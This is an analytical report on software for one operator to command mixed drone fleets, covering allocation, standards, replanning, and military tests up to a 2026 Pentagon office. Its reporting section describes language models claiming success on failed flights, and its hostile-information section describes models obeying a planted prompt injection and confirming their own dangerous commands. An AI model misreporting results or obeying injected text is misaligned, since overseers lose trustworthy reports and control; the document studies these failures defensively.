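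The two methods fail in different ways when radio links break. If the central planner loses contact with aircraft B before sending the plan, B has no task, and its sector goes unsearched until the planner reassigns it. If the link breaks later, B can finish its sector but can't receive changes. If the planner's own radio fails, all three vehicles keep their old orders, and none of them will take over from one that breaks down.

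An auction can continue after losing any one member, but missing messages cause conflicting assignments. If B never receives A's bid, both aircraft record themselves as the winner of sector 1 and fly there, leaving sector 2 empty until they resolve the conflict.

Lott and Honary (2026) measured this effect in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, using four simulated robots and ten places to visit. A standard auction method produced a complete and stable division of the work in 98 of 100 trials when every message arrived, but in only nine when half the messages were missing.

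Another method succeeded in all 100 trials under both conditions. Each robot computes the whole assignment itself, and robots with the same starting information reach the same answer without bidding. The test suited this method very well because every robot knew all the positions from the start and did not need the missing messages.

Lott and Honary also ran full missions, in which the robots moved around and relied on messages to learn which places the others had visited. Lost messages did surprisingly little harm in these missions. When 40% of messages were lost, the busiest robot using that second method travelled about 13% farther than with perfect links. Across all the conditions with lost messages, teams using this method made an average of 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission.

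In a coast search, missing a sector is much worse than searching one twice. A sensible design might therefore make the plan centrally and give every vehicle a full copy, with rules for taking over a sector when another vehicle stops reporting.

### Translating the plan for each vehicle

An aircraft's autopilot can't carry out an order to "search sector 2". It needs a list of points, with a height and speed for each leg. How far apart the legs should be depends on the camera. Iannoli and colleagues calculate the radius of the ground area that a downward-facing camera can see as:

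r = h × tan(FOV/2)

Here h is the height of the aircraft and FOV is the camera's angle of view. At a height of 100 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers 100 metres in every direction, so each pass covers a strip 200 metres wide. If sector 2 is 5 km long and 1 km wide, aircraft A must fly along it five times, a total of 25 km. At 60 km/h that takes 25 minutes, plus a little for the turns.

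The boat needs different instructions. It has no height to set, but it has to avoid shallow water, and its camera is close to the surface and covers less area. The orchestrator then has to send each vehicle its list in a format that the vehicle can process.

#### Common standards

Common standards reduce this work. Suppose five orchestrators have to work with 20 kinds of vehicle. If every pair needs its own translation program, engineers have to write 100 of them. With a common format, each orchestrator and each kind of vehicle needs only one, so 25 are enough.

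MAVLink is one such format. The two main open-source autopilots for drones, ArduPilot and PX4, use it to receive commands and report their status. Ramos Silva and Burke connected MAVLink to the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which language models use outside software. Twenty-one language models flew simulated drones through this single connection.

Iannoli and colleagues added a machine-readable description of each drone, which lists the commands it accepts and the information it can report. Planning software can look up these descriptions in a directory, so it can include a new vehicle without being rewritten. An orchestrator can also learn each maker's format from its documentation. Scout AI's product does this, according to Flaherty in *Swarm control*.

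The same word can have different meanings in two programs that use the same format. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, the software replied "success" when the drone had accepted a command to move, before it moved. Models often treated this reply as confirmation that the drone had arrived, and sent the next command too early. This error contributed to the largest group of failed flights. A standard for mixed fleets would have to define "accepted", "arrived" and "finished", as well as how to send them.

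### Monitoring and replanning

During the mission, the vehicles report their positions, batteries and faults, and the software compares these reports with the plan. If aircraft B develops a fault after three minutes and turns back before reaching sector 1, the software marks sector 1 as unassigned and repeats the calculation with the two remaining vehicles. Aircraft A will finish sector 2 about 30 minutes after launch and can then search sector 1 if it has enough battery and can finish by noon. Otherwise, the software has to warn the operator that part of the coast will go unsearched.

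In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Borate, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of replanning on real robots. The researchers knocked an object off the back of a four-legged robot that was carrying it. The language model coordinating the robots commanded a second robot, which had an arm, to interrupt its own task and pick the object up. Because the arm was too short to reach the back of a standing robot, the model also commanded the four-legged robot to sit. Both robots then resumed their original tasks. This worked in nine of ten trials, and in the tenth the model put the steps in the wrong order.

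In another experiment, a robot arm tried to drop a ball into a box and missed. None of the robots could pick the ball up, so the model generated a request for a person to do it, and the robots then completed the delivery in all five trials. An aircraft over the sea usually has nobody nearby to help, so its planner needs more alternatives that don't require a person's help.

#### When a vehicle loses contact

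Every vehicle also needs a rule for what to do when its radio link fails. It can continue, wait or go home. The Navy's boats in 2014 stopped where they were, but doing that here would leave the coast unsearched. A vehicle on an unarmed search can reasonably finish its sector and then return.

The vehicle can only do this if it carries its instructions. A ground robot used by Cladera and colleagues failed a mission because it lost contact with the remote language model planning its steps. Ramos Silva and Burke avoided this problem by storing the whole flight plan in the software nearest the drone. In one simulation, a survey lasting almost 38 minutes continued even though the program that had started it was out of contact for four minutes.

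Vehicles can also carry messages for one another. In Cladera and colleagues' system, the aircraft maps an area, then looks for the ground robots and sends them the map when it comes within range. The map was about 40 kilobytes after ten minutes, so a short contact was enough to send it. In the coast search, an aircraft could bring a map to the boat in the same way.

### Reporting to the operator

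After the search, the orchestrator has to report the result to the operator, and it can't rely on a language model's own account. Ramos Silva and Burke recorded 124 failed flights, and in 62 of them the model reported success. In 28 of these false reports, the model repeated or misread a message from the researchers' software. Nothing in the software's messages supported the other 34.

Conventional software can also produce false status reports. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' simulations, the route planner reported "All agents arrived" while one robot was still at its starting point. The software had dropped that robot from the plan after a problem and then checked only the others.

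The same mistake could be serious in the coast search. After aircraft B turns back, the software might remove sector 1 from the plan and report "search complete" when the other two vehicles finish. That report would match the new plan but not the operator's order. If the fishing boat is in sector 1, people might stop looking for it.

The report should therefore start from the original order and mark each sector as searched, partly searched or not searched. Conventional software can mark the sectors using the vehicles' position records. A language model can still put the result into a readable sentence, as long as the operator can also see the record.

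### False and hostile information

The checks depend on accurate information. A geofence check, for example, uses the aircraft's position, so if an enemy sends false satellite signals, the software may approve a route that actually crosses the boundary. Ramos Silva and Burke's safety results assume that the position data is correct. The software can partly defend against false signals by comparing several independent sources, such as satellite positions, camera images and the distance flown, and acting cautiously when they differ.

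Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both orders and information as text. An attacker could hide an instruction in a message or document that the model reads during the mission, and the model might follow it. Strachan thinks such attacks may be easier than conventional hacking, and warns that an enemy could also tamper with the data used to train the model.

Ramos Silva and Burke planted a hostile instruction in text that the models read. Most models refused to follow it, but a few obeyed. The software asked for confirmation before dangerous commands, but this did not help because the request went to the model, which confirmed. The researchers concluded that confirmation should go to a person through a channel that the model can neither read nor write to. Limits that the model could not change, such as the maximum height, held in every test.

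This protects against drastic commands better than against subtle ones. A false message that another team has already searched sector 1 would break no safety rule. To catch it, the orchestrator would need to verify who sent the message and check that the sender is allowed to change the order.

### How well language models direct groups of robots

Researchers have now tested complete systems that turn an order into robot movement. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, National University of Defense Technology, China) describes the largest of these tests, with 1,500 tasks written in ordinary language for groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones. The drones could see only their immediate surroundings, and hidden checks determined whether they had completed each task.

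| Study | Robots | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 30 simulated drones | 1,500 varied tasks | 31% to 70%, depending on the system |
| Iannoli and colleagues | 10 simulated drones | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Best model 100% |
| Iannoli and colleagues | 10 simulated drones | Form a star without collisions | Best model 60% |
| Iannoli and colleagues | 10 simulated drones | Read sensors and decide on irrigation | Best model 90% |
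| Cladera and colleagues | One real aircraft and a ground robot | Investigate a chemical spill | 5 of 6 trials |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success, but each study's results show what was difficult.

Zhang and colleagues' best system completed 98% of basic operations but only 54% of the tasks that required several drones to coordinate. In the area-search missions, which are the most similar to the coast search, it completed 80% of the tasks. Many of the failed tasks were nearly complete. On average, the drones met 85% of the conditions in each task, but a task failed if they missed even one.

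Success depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues compared a simple loop of reasoning and acting with a fixed routine that made the model observe, plan, act and verify. The routine raised a weaker model's success rate from 31% to 58% but a stronger model's only from 64% to 70%, so better models apparently need less help of this kind.

In Iannoli and colleagues' tests, some models sent the drones to the right places but failed to land them all. Largely for this reason, GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 20% of the area-coverage runs with the planning tool. In the star formation, the researchers deliberately gave the drones long, crossing routes, and some collided. Two of the six models never completed that mission. The models tested are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

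Cladera and colleagues' test was small, but it used real machines outdoors and shows why a mixed team is useful. The ground robot never found the spill without a map, but the team succeeded in five of six trials with the aircraft's map.

None of these tests included an enemy, and most of them used simulations. Researchers also rarely tested whether a language model was necessary. Ramos Silva and Burke did, by writing an ordinary script for eight of their missions. After they fixed the faults in their own software, the script completed all eight missions, faster than the models and with exact timing. If a coast guard searches the same coast every morning, a script is the better choice. A language model is useful when nobody knows in advance what the operator will ask for.

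### How errors add up

A high success rate for single orders can still mean frequent mistakes over a whole mission. Suppose the software understands 98% of orders correctly and the operator gives 30 in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that it understands all 30 is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So the chance of a day without a misunderstanding is only about 55%. For that chance to reach 95%, the software would have to understand about 99.8% of orders.

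The result is worse if several steps can go wrong. Suppose each order passes through five steps, such as recognising the speech and dividing the work, and each step is 98% reliable. An order has about a 90% chance of getting through correctly. The chance that 30 orders all get through correctly is about 5%.

Checks improve the odds a great deal. If the software misunderstands 2% of orders but the operator or the checking program catches nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.2% of orders go wrong, and the chance that all 30 go well rises to about 94%. Nine in ten is optimistic for mistakes like the wrong formation, which the automatic checks missed. An operator who approves 30 plans a day may also start to approve them without looking.

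Real errors are not independent either. A noisy engine or an unusual accent can cause errors in many orders in a row, while a quiet day may pass without any. A mistake can also affect later orders. If the software has marked the wrong sector as searched, it may carry out the next order correctly and still send an aircraft to the wrong place. The Pentagon would therefore learn more from testing 30 orders in one continuous mission than from 30 separate tests with one order each.

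## What comparable software has been shown to do

Most of those language-model tests were simulations without an enemy. Armed forces and companies have also tested group control on real drones, and Ukrainian units use it in combat. In the publicly described cases from 2025 and 2026, one person or a small crew typically directed three to eight drones in combat and about 20 in a military exercise.

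The number of drones in a demonstration is a poor measure of how much the software did. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send pictures to operators on the ground. Software can coordinate a flight like this by giving each drone a route that keeps it clear of the others. Coordinating decisions is harder. If a drone crashes, for example, the software has to detect the loss and send another drone to take its place. An orchestrator has to coordinate both flight and decisions, but a video of a flight in which nothing goes wrong shows only coordinated flight.

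### Swarm Forge

In the Pentagon's first Swarm Forge experiment, in January 2026, one drone led three others against three mock tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that the test took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, with live explosives and inflatable targets. A defence official said that a single operator commanded three different types of drone through a common communication system. The group was therefore slightly mixed, although every vehicle was a small aircraft.

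Accounts differ on who picked the targets. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion told Breaking Defense that the operator designated the targets. Both could be true if the leader's camera found the tanks and the operator then marked them on a screen. The Defense Post describes a similar arrangement, in which the operator sets the objectives and the software handles navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. The official did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether or how the drones used AI.

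The test conditions were easy. The inflatable tanks used as targets couldn't hide or shoot back, and DefenseScoop mentions no jamming. The operator also had few decisions to make because there were only three targets. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the test, told DefenseScoop that commanders might one day face swarms of hundreds, but that how to handle such ratios was still an "open ended question".

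Auterion (2026) called the test a "global first". The Pentagon claimed only that it was the first armed swarm on American soil. Israel had reportedly used a swarm in Gaza in 2021.

Auterion had already used the same software, Nemyx, with larger groups. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that at least 20 quadcopters flew as a swarm during a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. A picture from the exercise shows an operator selecting four vehicles, which the drones then attacked on their own.

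A demonstration in Munich the following month used only ten drones, but they came from three manufacturers, which makes it more relevant to AVO. Two fixed-wing aircraft scouted while eight small attack drones struck. Auterion's chief executive says the software can support hundreds of drones, but that is what it was designed for, and the most it has flown is far fewer.

### Fury

Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator is the product most like AVO. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, Fury drafts a plan, and a person approves it before any vehicle moves. NextGen Defense describes company footage in which ground vehicles drove to hidden positions and launched drones to search for a target. One drone attacked the target while another watched and produced a report. The size of the fleet is unclear because NextGen Defense describes several ground vehicles, while Flaherty describes only one.

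Flaherty reports that Fury ran on real hardware without a script or manual intervention, and that it redirected the other vehicles when one drone found the target. If so, the software was coordinating decisions across air and land, which is much of what the Pentagon wants from AVO. But Scout AI chose the place, the target and the footage, and a video of one success doesn't show how often the system works.

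The person approved the plan before any drone had found the target. Neither account mentions a further approval before the attack, although Flaherty says a human operator supervised the mission. If the drone had found a similar vehicle belonging to someone else, approving the plan would not have prevented the mistake, and the supervisor would have had to notice it in time.

### Hivemind

Shield AI calls its Hivemind software an "AI pilot". It runs on the drone itself and can coordinate with copies on other drones. In May 2026 Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen Hivemind for the LUCAS, a long-range one-way attack drone. Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, puts the drone's price at around $35,000 and reports that flight tests were due to start in July.

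The tests were to lead to a fall demonstration in which one operator would command ten or more LUCAS drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program*. Humans would keep control of any decision to strike. Shield AI (2026) said the drones would adapt to changing conditions in real time, so the demonstration could test the drones' decisions as well as their flying. The Pentagon's research office did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about the timetable, and neither it nor Shield AI appears to have announced a result by early December. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of a delay, since the Pentagon often does not release test results.

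The LUCAS drone can fly hundreds of miles, far beyond the reach of an ordinary radio link. Newdick explains that a few drones with satellite terminals could pass messages between the operator and the rest of the swarm. This is cheaper than putting a terminal on every drone, but if an enemy shot down those few, the operator would lose contact with the whole swarm.

#### Better aim or better coordination?

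Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told Newdick that the company had shipped hundreds of AI pilots to Ukraine for one-way attack drones. He said that ten in ten now hit their targets, up from one in ten. One model costs $8,000, including about $1,000 for the AI pilot. By Tseng's figures, the drones needed for one hit used to cost $70,000 (ten at $7,000 each) and now cost $8,000.

A perfect record is hard to believe when the other side shoots at drones, and Tseng did not say how many flights there were. But the AI pilot would be worth buying even at a much lower hit rate, since at five in ten each hit would cost $16,000.

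These figures measure how well each drone aims, so they don't show that Hivemind can coordinate a group. But better aim reduces how many drones an operator has to command. If each target takes one drone instead of ten, an attack on 20 targets needs 20 drones instead of 200, and a much less capable orchestrator might be enough.

#### Tests of coordination since June

Shield AI's test in Oklahoma, reported in June, provides better evidence of coordination. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes it as the first time Hivemind had coordinated several types of aircraft in this way. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports that Shield AI's V-BAT, which can circle for hours, relayed messages between a ground station and faster Hornet attack drones made by Destinus. It also reports that people loaded a general plan before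 take-off, and that Hivemind changed the routes and reassigned targets during the flight without human help.

That goes well beyond formation flying. However, the claims come from the company, and InternetUA's account is third-hand. The account also says the relay worked despite enemy jamming, but this may describe what the system is for rather than what happened in the Oklahoma test.

Hivemind has also steered boats. In August, TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* reported that a group of them had used radar and camera images to identify and escort a vessel in Taiwan. The US Navy's boats did something similar in Chesapeake Bay in 2016. In September, Shield AI announced another test of boats working together at sea, using Kraken's K3 Scouts, according to Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026).

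In November, Hivemind flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft together for the first time. These are large unmanned aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the unmanned aircraft also practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see.

One program can therefore run on very different machines, which is encouraging for AVO. But the reports describe aircraft working with aircraft and boats with boats, not one operator commanding both at once.

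### Military trials and partial tools

The Royal Navy combined air and sea drones in a trial in late July 2026. The Royal Navy (2026) said several unmanned systems had worked "seamlessly" with a modified Wildcat helicopter over considerable distances. Aircrew, drone operators and technical experts took part, so the trial is better evidence that the machines could work together than that one person could command them.

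In June, Australian, American and British soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. The drones picked out targets in woodland by themselves, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Finding a target under trees is harder than finding an inflatable tank in the open. The soldiers programmed the drones themselves, whereas developers commanded Raytheon's swarm in OFFSET. The trial was part of an annual experiment that brings soldiers together with scientists and companies, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), so the soldiers may have had a lot of expert help.

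Other manufacturers are also developing ways for one person to control several drones. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of SwarmMaster, a French system for one operator, and its *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports an Israeli company's claim to have demonstrated this kind of control. The US Air Force included swarming tactics in a July event for makers of small drones, according to Casem (2026) in *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2*. In September it was still looking for swarms to guard its bases, according to Peck (2026) in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, so it presumably did not yet have one it considered good enough.

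The Navy has software called OCDSS for planning such missions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes a demonstration of it in Maryland. The program runs thousands of simulations to find which combination and arrangement of drones and sensors best suits a mission. It could recommend sending two boats and three aircraft to watch a harbour, for instance, but it would not command them once they set off or change the plan if one broke down. The Navy had also tried it in a port-security exercise in August 2024.

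In August 2025 the Army signed agreements worth about $15.5 million with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to make its existing infantry vehicles drive themselves, according to *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). Each company had to deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. The Army doesn't appear to have published the results. They would be useful for judging AVO, because an operator who often has to help stuck vehicles can't command many of them, however capable the orchestrator is.

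### Combat use in Ukraine

The most convincing evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones face jamming and gunfire and soldiers have little reason to keep using software that doesn't help them.

#### Swarmer

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, makes the best-known swarm software in the war. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on a night attack in which the software coordinated only three drones. The operator set a search area and ordered the drones to attack once they had located the target. One drone scouted and plotted a route, and the others decided when to strike. The software can also adjust the plan if a drone's battery runs low.

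Units usually flew three drones at a time and sometimes as many as eight. Swarmer had tested up to 25 and was preparing to test 100. The software reduced the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. For a group of three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. This is a large saving for an army short of soldiers, but it is still far from one person commanding a fleet. If the same crew can handle eight drones, there are almost three drones per person.

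Larger groups also strain the radio network. Swarmer's drones once exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. If each drone sends a separate update to every other drone, a group of *n* drones sends *n*(*n* − 1) messages in each round. Three drones send 6 messages, eight send 56, 25 send 600, and 100 would send 9,900. Engineers can reduce the load by having each drone broadcast one message to all the others, or by sending fewer updates, which leaves the drones acting on older information.

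It is unclear how common such swarms are. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024. But Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* quotes Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, as saying in 2026 that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British think tank RUSI, says that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

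People are probably counting different things. Alex Fink, Swarmer's American chief executive, told the news agency AFP, the Kyiv Post's source, that the software works in two ways. It can fly several drones to an area, where human pilots take over and attack, or operators can select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. A mission of the first kind uses Swarmer's technology, but few people would call it a swarm attack. The 100,000 missions may also include flights by single drones.

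Fink said the technology was not ready to decide what counts as a valid target. RUSI suggests calling most current systems "single operator, multi-platform" instead of swarms, a term that also describes AVO's aim better.

#### Five bombers, one pilot

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses simpler software to reduce the number of pilots it needs. Its heavy bombers fly to targets 35 to 60 km away, which takes more than 25 minutes each way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how the software flies up to five bombers along planned routes, while one pilot connects to each for only a few minutes to line up the strike.

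The fan-out formula shows why this works. Suppose each bomber flies by itself for 50 minutes and needs the pilot's attention for five. The fan-out is then 50/5 + 1 = 11, so a pilot with five bombers has plenty of spare time. But the bombers have to strike one at a time, so if each strike takes five minutes, the fifth can't begin until 20 minutes after the first. That is fine for a series of separate targets, but not for an attack meant to overwhelm a defence all at once, which is where the case for an orchestrator is strongest.

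According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator planning cargo flights marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, even under jamming. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes.

The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. It doesn't say how many drones were in a group or how many deliveries the battalion made before, and extra drones or better weather could also have helped. Still, the ministry is describing regular use at the front, where conditions are worse than in a staged demonstration. The software coordinates the flights, and a person still makes the delicate decisions at the end.

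Reconnaissance may suit one-operator control even better. Euromaidan Press quotes Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering sells navigation modules, as saying that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. A drone can fly to an observation point, watch for half an hour and return while the pilot only turns the camera. If the pilot looks away for two minutes, the drone might miss something, but it won't crash or hit the wrong target.

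Ground robots are much further behind. The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid lets its robots cross only short stretches without a radio link before an operator resumes control, because front-line roads are cratered and unmarked. An officer in a drone brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed. That is a reason for caution about Fury's video, which shows such a launch.

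### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States first used LUCAS drones in combat on 28 February 2026, at the start of the war. Central Command would not tell DefenseScoop how many it had launched. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* lists swarming among the drone's capabilities, but Newdick writes that the LUCAS drones used in Iran had no AI pilots. There is no good public evidence that the drones coordinated their attacks.

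The war showed how much damage drones can do without such software. Horowitz and Kahn write in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 Iranian drones aimed at it by 2 March. They call this way of fighting "precise mass", meaning the use of many cheap weapons that are each accurate enough to hit a chosen target. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* distinguishes attacks that rely on numbers from swarms that adapt as they go.

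FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) used published videos and images to study how long-endurance American drones found Iranian air defences. In some cases the drones passed target data to other weapons, which then attacked. AVO is supposed to support target sharing too, but the videos don't show whether software or people chose the weapon.

### China

China's progress is harder to judge. Scientific American reports that the country is developing the Jiutian, a 10-tonne "mothership" drone. Carrying many drones to a battle is a different problem from coordinating them there. RUSI cautions that popular images of Chinese swarms sometimes come from light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed, so the drones make no decisions.

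The Chinese research by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because they reported failures as well as successes, but all their drones were simulated. Their results don't show how many real drones a Chinese operator can command, and the Chinese military may have better systems that it keeps secret.

### The cases compared

| Case | Vehicles | What people did | What the software did | Conditions | Evidence |
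|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemyx, Hawaii, November 2025 | At least 20 quadcopters | Marked targets | Carried out the attacks | Military exercise | Company account |
| Nemyx, Munich, December 2025 | 10 aircraft from three makers | Unclear | Combined scouting and attack | Staged | Company account |
| Swarm Forge, January 2026 | 4 small aircraft | Designated targets, by Auterion's account | Flew the drones and timed the strikes | Inflatable tanks | Government test |
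| Fury, 2026 | One or more ground vehicles, several drones | Gave the order and approved the plan | Divided and reassigned the work | Staged | Company video |
| Hivemind, Oklahoma, June 2026 | V-BAT and Hornet aircraft | Loaded a general plan | Changed routes and reassigned targets | Test flight; jamming unclear | Company account |
| Hivemind, Taiwan, August 2026 | Several boats | Unclear | Identified and escorted a vessel | On the water | Press report |
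| Hivemind, November 2026 | Several combat aircraft | Unclear | Flew in formation and practised tactics | Test flight | Press report |
| Salisbury Plain, June 2026 | Swarms of drones | Programmed the drones | Picked out targets | Woodland | Government test |
| Royal Navy, July 2026 | Air and sea drones with a helicopter | Several people operated them | Unclear | Long distances | Government test |
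| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually 3 drones, up to 8 | Set the area and ordered the attack | Divided roles and timed strikes | Combat | Company and officer, through the press |
| Lasar's Group, Ukraine | Up to 5 bombers | Lined up each strike | Flew the routes | Combat | Press report |
| Cargo flights, Ukraine | Groups of unstated size | Chose the area, flew the last minutes | Planned routes without collisions | Combat, jamming, no GPS | Government account |
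| LUCAS, Iran, 2026 | Undisclosed number | Unclear | No AI pilot | Combat | Government and press |

The table supports a modest version of the Pentagon's claim. One person can already look after several similar aircraft if they mostly fly themselves and need attention at different times. Ukrainian units do this in combat. The evidence for coordinated decisions is weaker and comes mainly from Fury, the Oklahoma test and Swarmer. Only Swarmer's software has made such decisions in a war, usually with three drones.

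Tests can also involve many more drones than units fly together in combat. Swarmer tested 25 drones together, but units usually flew three. Some of that gap may come from the price of the drones or the size of the targets rather than from the software. Still, if AVO's results show one person commanding 40 vehicles on a test range, it would be unwise to expect the same number in combat.

The hardest part of AVO's goal, having one person command aircraft, boats and ground vehicles together, has the least evidence behind it. None of the cases is a government test in which one person did this. Fury's video combines air and ground vehicles, but Scout AI staged it. The Royal Navy combined air and sea drones, but several people operated them.

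Companies also have a strong incentive to publicize their successes and not their failures. Complete results from 50 missions, including the failures, would be better evidence than another video, even if the fleet had only five vehicles.

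## Who runs the programme since July 2026

The office of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS) will probably decide whether to buy the winning software and how much of the test results to publish. DRPM-UxS is also the title of the person in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the office after AVO had begun, in a memo that he signed on 29 June 2026 and the Pentagon released on 1 July.

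"Direct reporting" means the manager answers to the Pentagon's top leaders rather than to one of the services. The Pentagon first used this arrangement in July 2025 for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*. It later used it for submarines and for a group of Air Force programmes that includes the B-21 bomber. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the aim was to cut through bureaucracy.

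### What the office controls

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth calls the office the "single joint integrator" for unmanned and autonomous programmes. He does not mention AVO, but it almost certainly belongs to the office, whose portfolio includes autonomy, AI and swarming software.

| In the portfolio | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) | Larger aircraft, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
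| Unmanned surface vessels | The Navy's current medium unmanned vessel |
| Unmanned underwater vessels | Shared with the manager for submarines |
| Unmanned ground vehicles | None named |
| Autonomy, AI and swarming software | None named |
| Defences against drones | None named |

The office also has no authority over drone programmes that already count as major acquisition programmes, a legal category for the most expensive purchases. It can only coordinate with their managers on data formats, communications and interfaces. Before an AVO operator could send small drones ahead of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, two organisations would have to agree on how the machines connect.

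The memo changes the position of every organisation that launched AVO. DAWG's staff stay where they are, but DRPM-UxS now directs their missions and funding. DIU becomes the main contact for companies that want to sell drones or autonomy software. The Navy, like the other services, must follow DRPM-UxS's directions on buying drones, as far as the law allows.

The office's power over technical standards is probably its most useful one for AVO. An orchestrator's maker now has to write a translation for each vehicle model, but DRPM-UxS could shift that work to the vehicle makers by requiring every new drone to accept the same commands. Hegseth named OMS/UCI, a family of standards that the Air Force developed for connecting aircraft systems and controlling unmanned vehicles. Someone would still have to write translations for the many small drones that use MAVLink instead, and for drones the Pentagon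 has already bought.

DRPM-UxS decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any system if the law allows. For a drone, the production decision means paying a factory to build thousands. AVO is software, which costs almost nothing to copy, so the equivalent decision is how many units should rely on it.

Hegseth gave the manager 90 days from appointment to list every existing programme that falls under the office, and 120 days to plan the criteria for moving systems into production. Breaking Defense reported on 1 July that the memo named nobody for the job. If the deadlines count from 30 September, when Hegseth appointed Owen West, the list is due on 29 December and the production plan on 28 January 2027.

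### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

DRPM-UxS can buy drones but has no say in how commanders use them in operations. Hegseth wants a new military command that would buy drones and have a say in how they are used.

His plan has grown during the year. In April he told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Inside Government Contracts. A sub-unified command is a smaller headquarters inside an existing command. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a full command under a four-star general. On 30 September Hegseth also proposed a full command.

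A combatant command directs forces from all the services, either in one region or for one kind of task. Peniston (2026) noted in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the Autonomous Warfare Command would be the 12th. Vincent reported that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". These would let it buy equipment and shape careers somewhat as the Army or Navy does. Special Operations Command already has some powers of this kind.

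#### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with cheap longbows beat a larger French army in expensive armour. (Vincent pointed out that France went on to win the war.)

West, its chief executive, is a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader. He also runs DRPM-UxS while on leave as director of DIU, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026). A Pentagon official told Vincent that West reports directly to Hegseth, whereas the June memo had placed the manager under the deputy secretary. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, previously led the development of unmanned boats and aircraft for a Navy special operations unit. Hegseth made West responsible for resources and scale, and Strasiser for what works in combat.

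Travis Metz, who managed the Drone Dominance purchases, became acting head of DIU. Bonnie Evangelista, who helped found a Pentagon marketplace for commercial AI, now leads buying at DRPM-UxS, according to sources cited in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026).

Metz is the third person to run DIU since AVO began, and DAWG has also changed its director. The October changes came too late to explain why the AVO Challenge missed its original schedule, which implied a date in August. They may have lengthened the delay, since new leaders often want to review a decision before they sign a contract.

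#### The dates

West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 15 December 2026 | Hold an industry day (announced separately) |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
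| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

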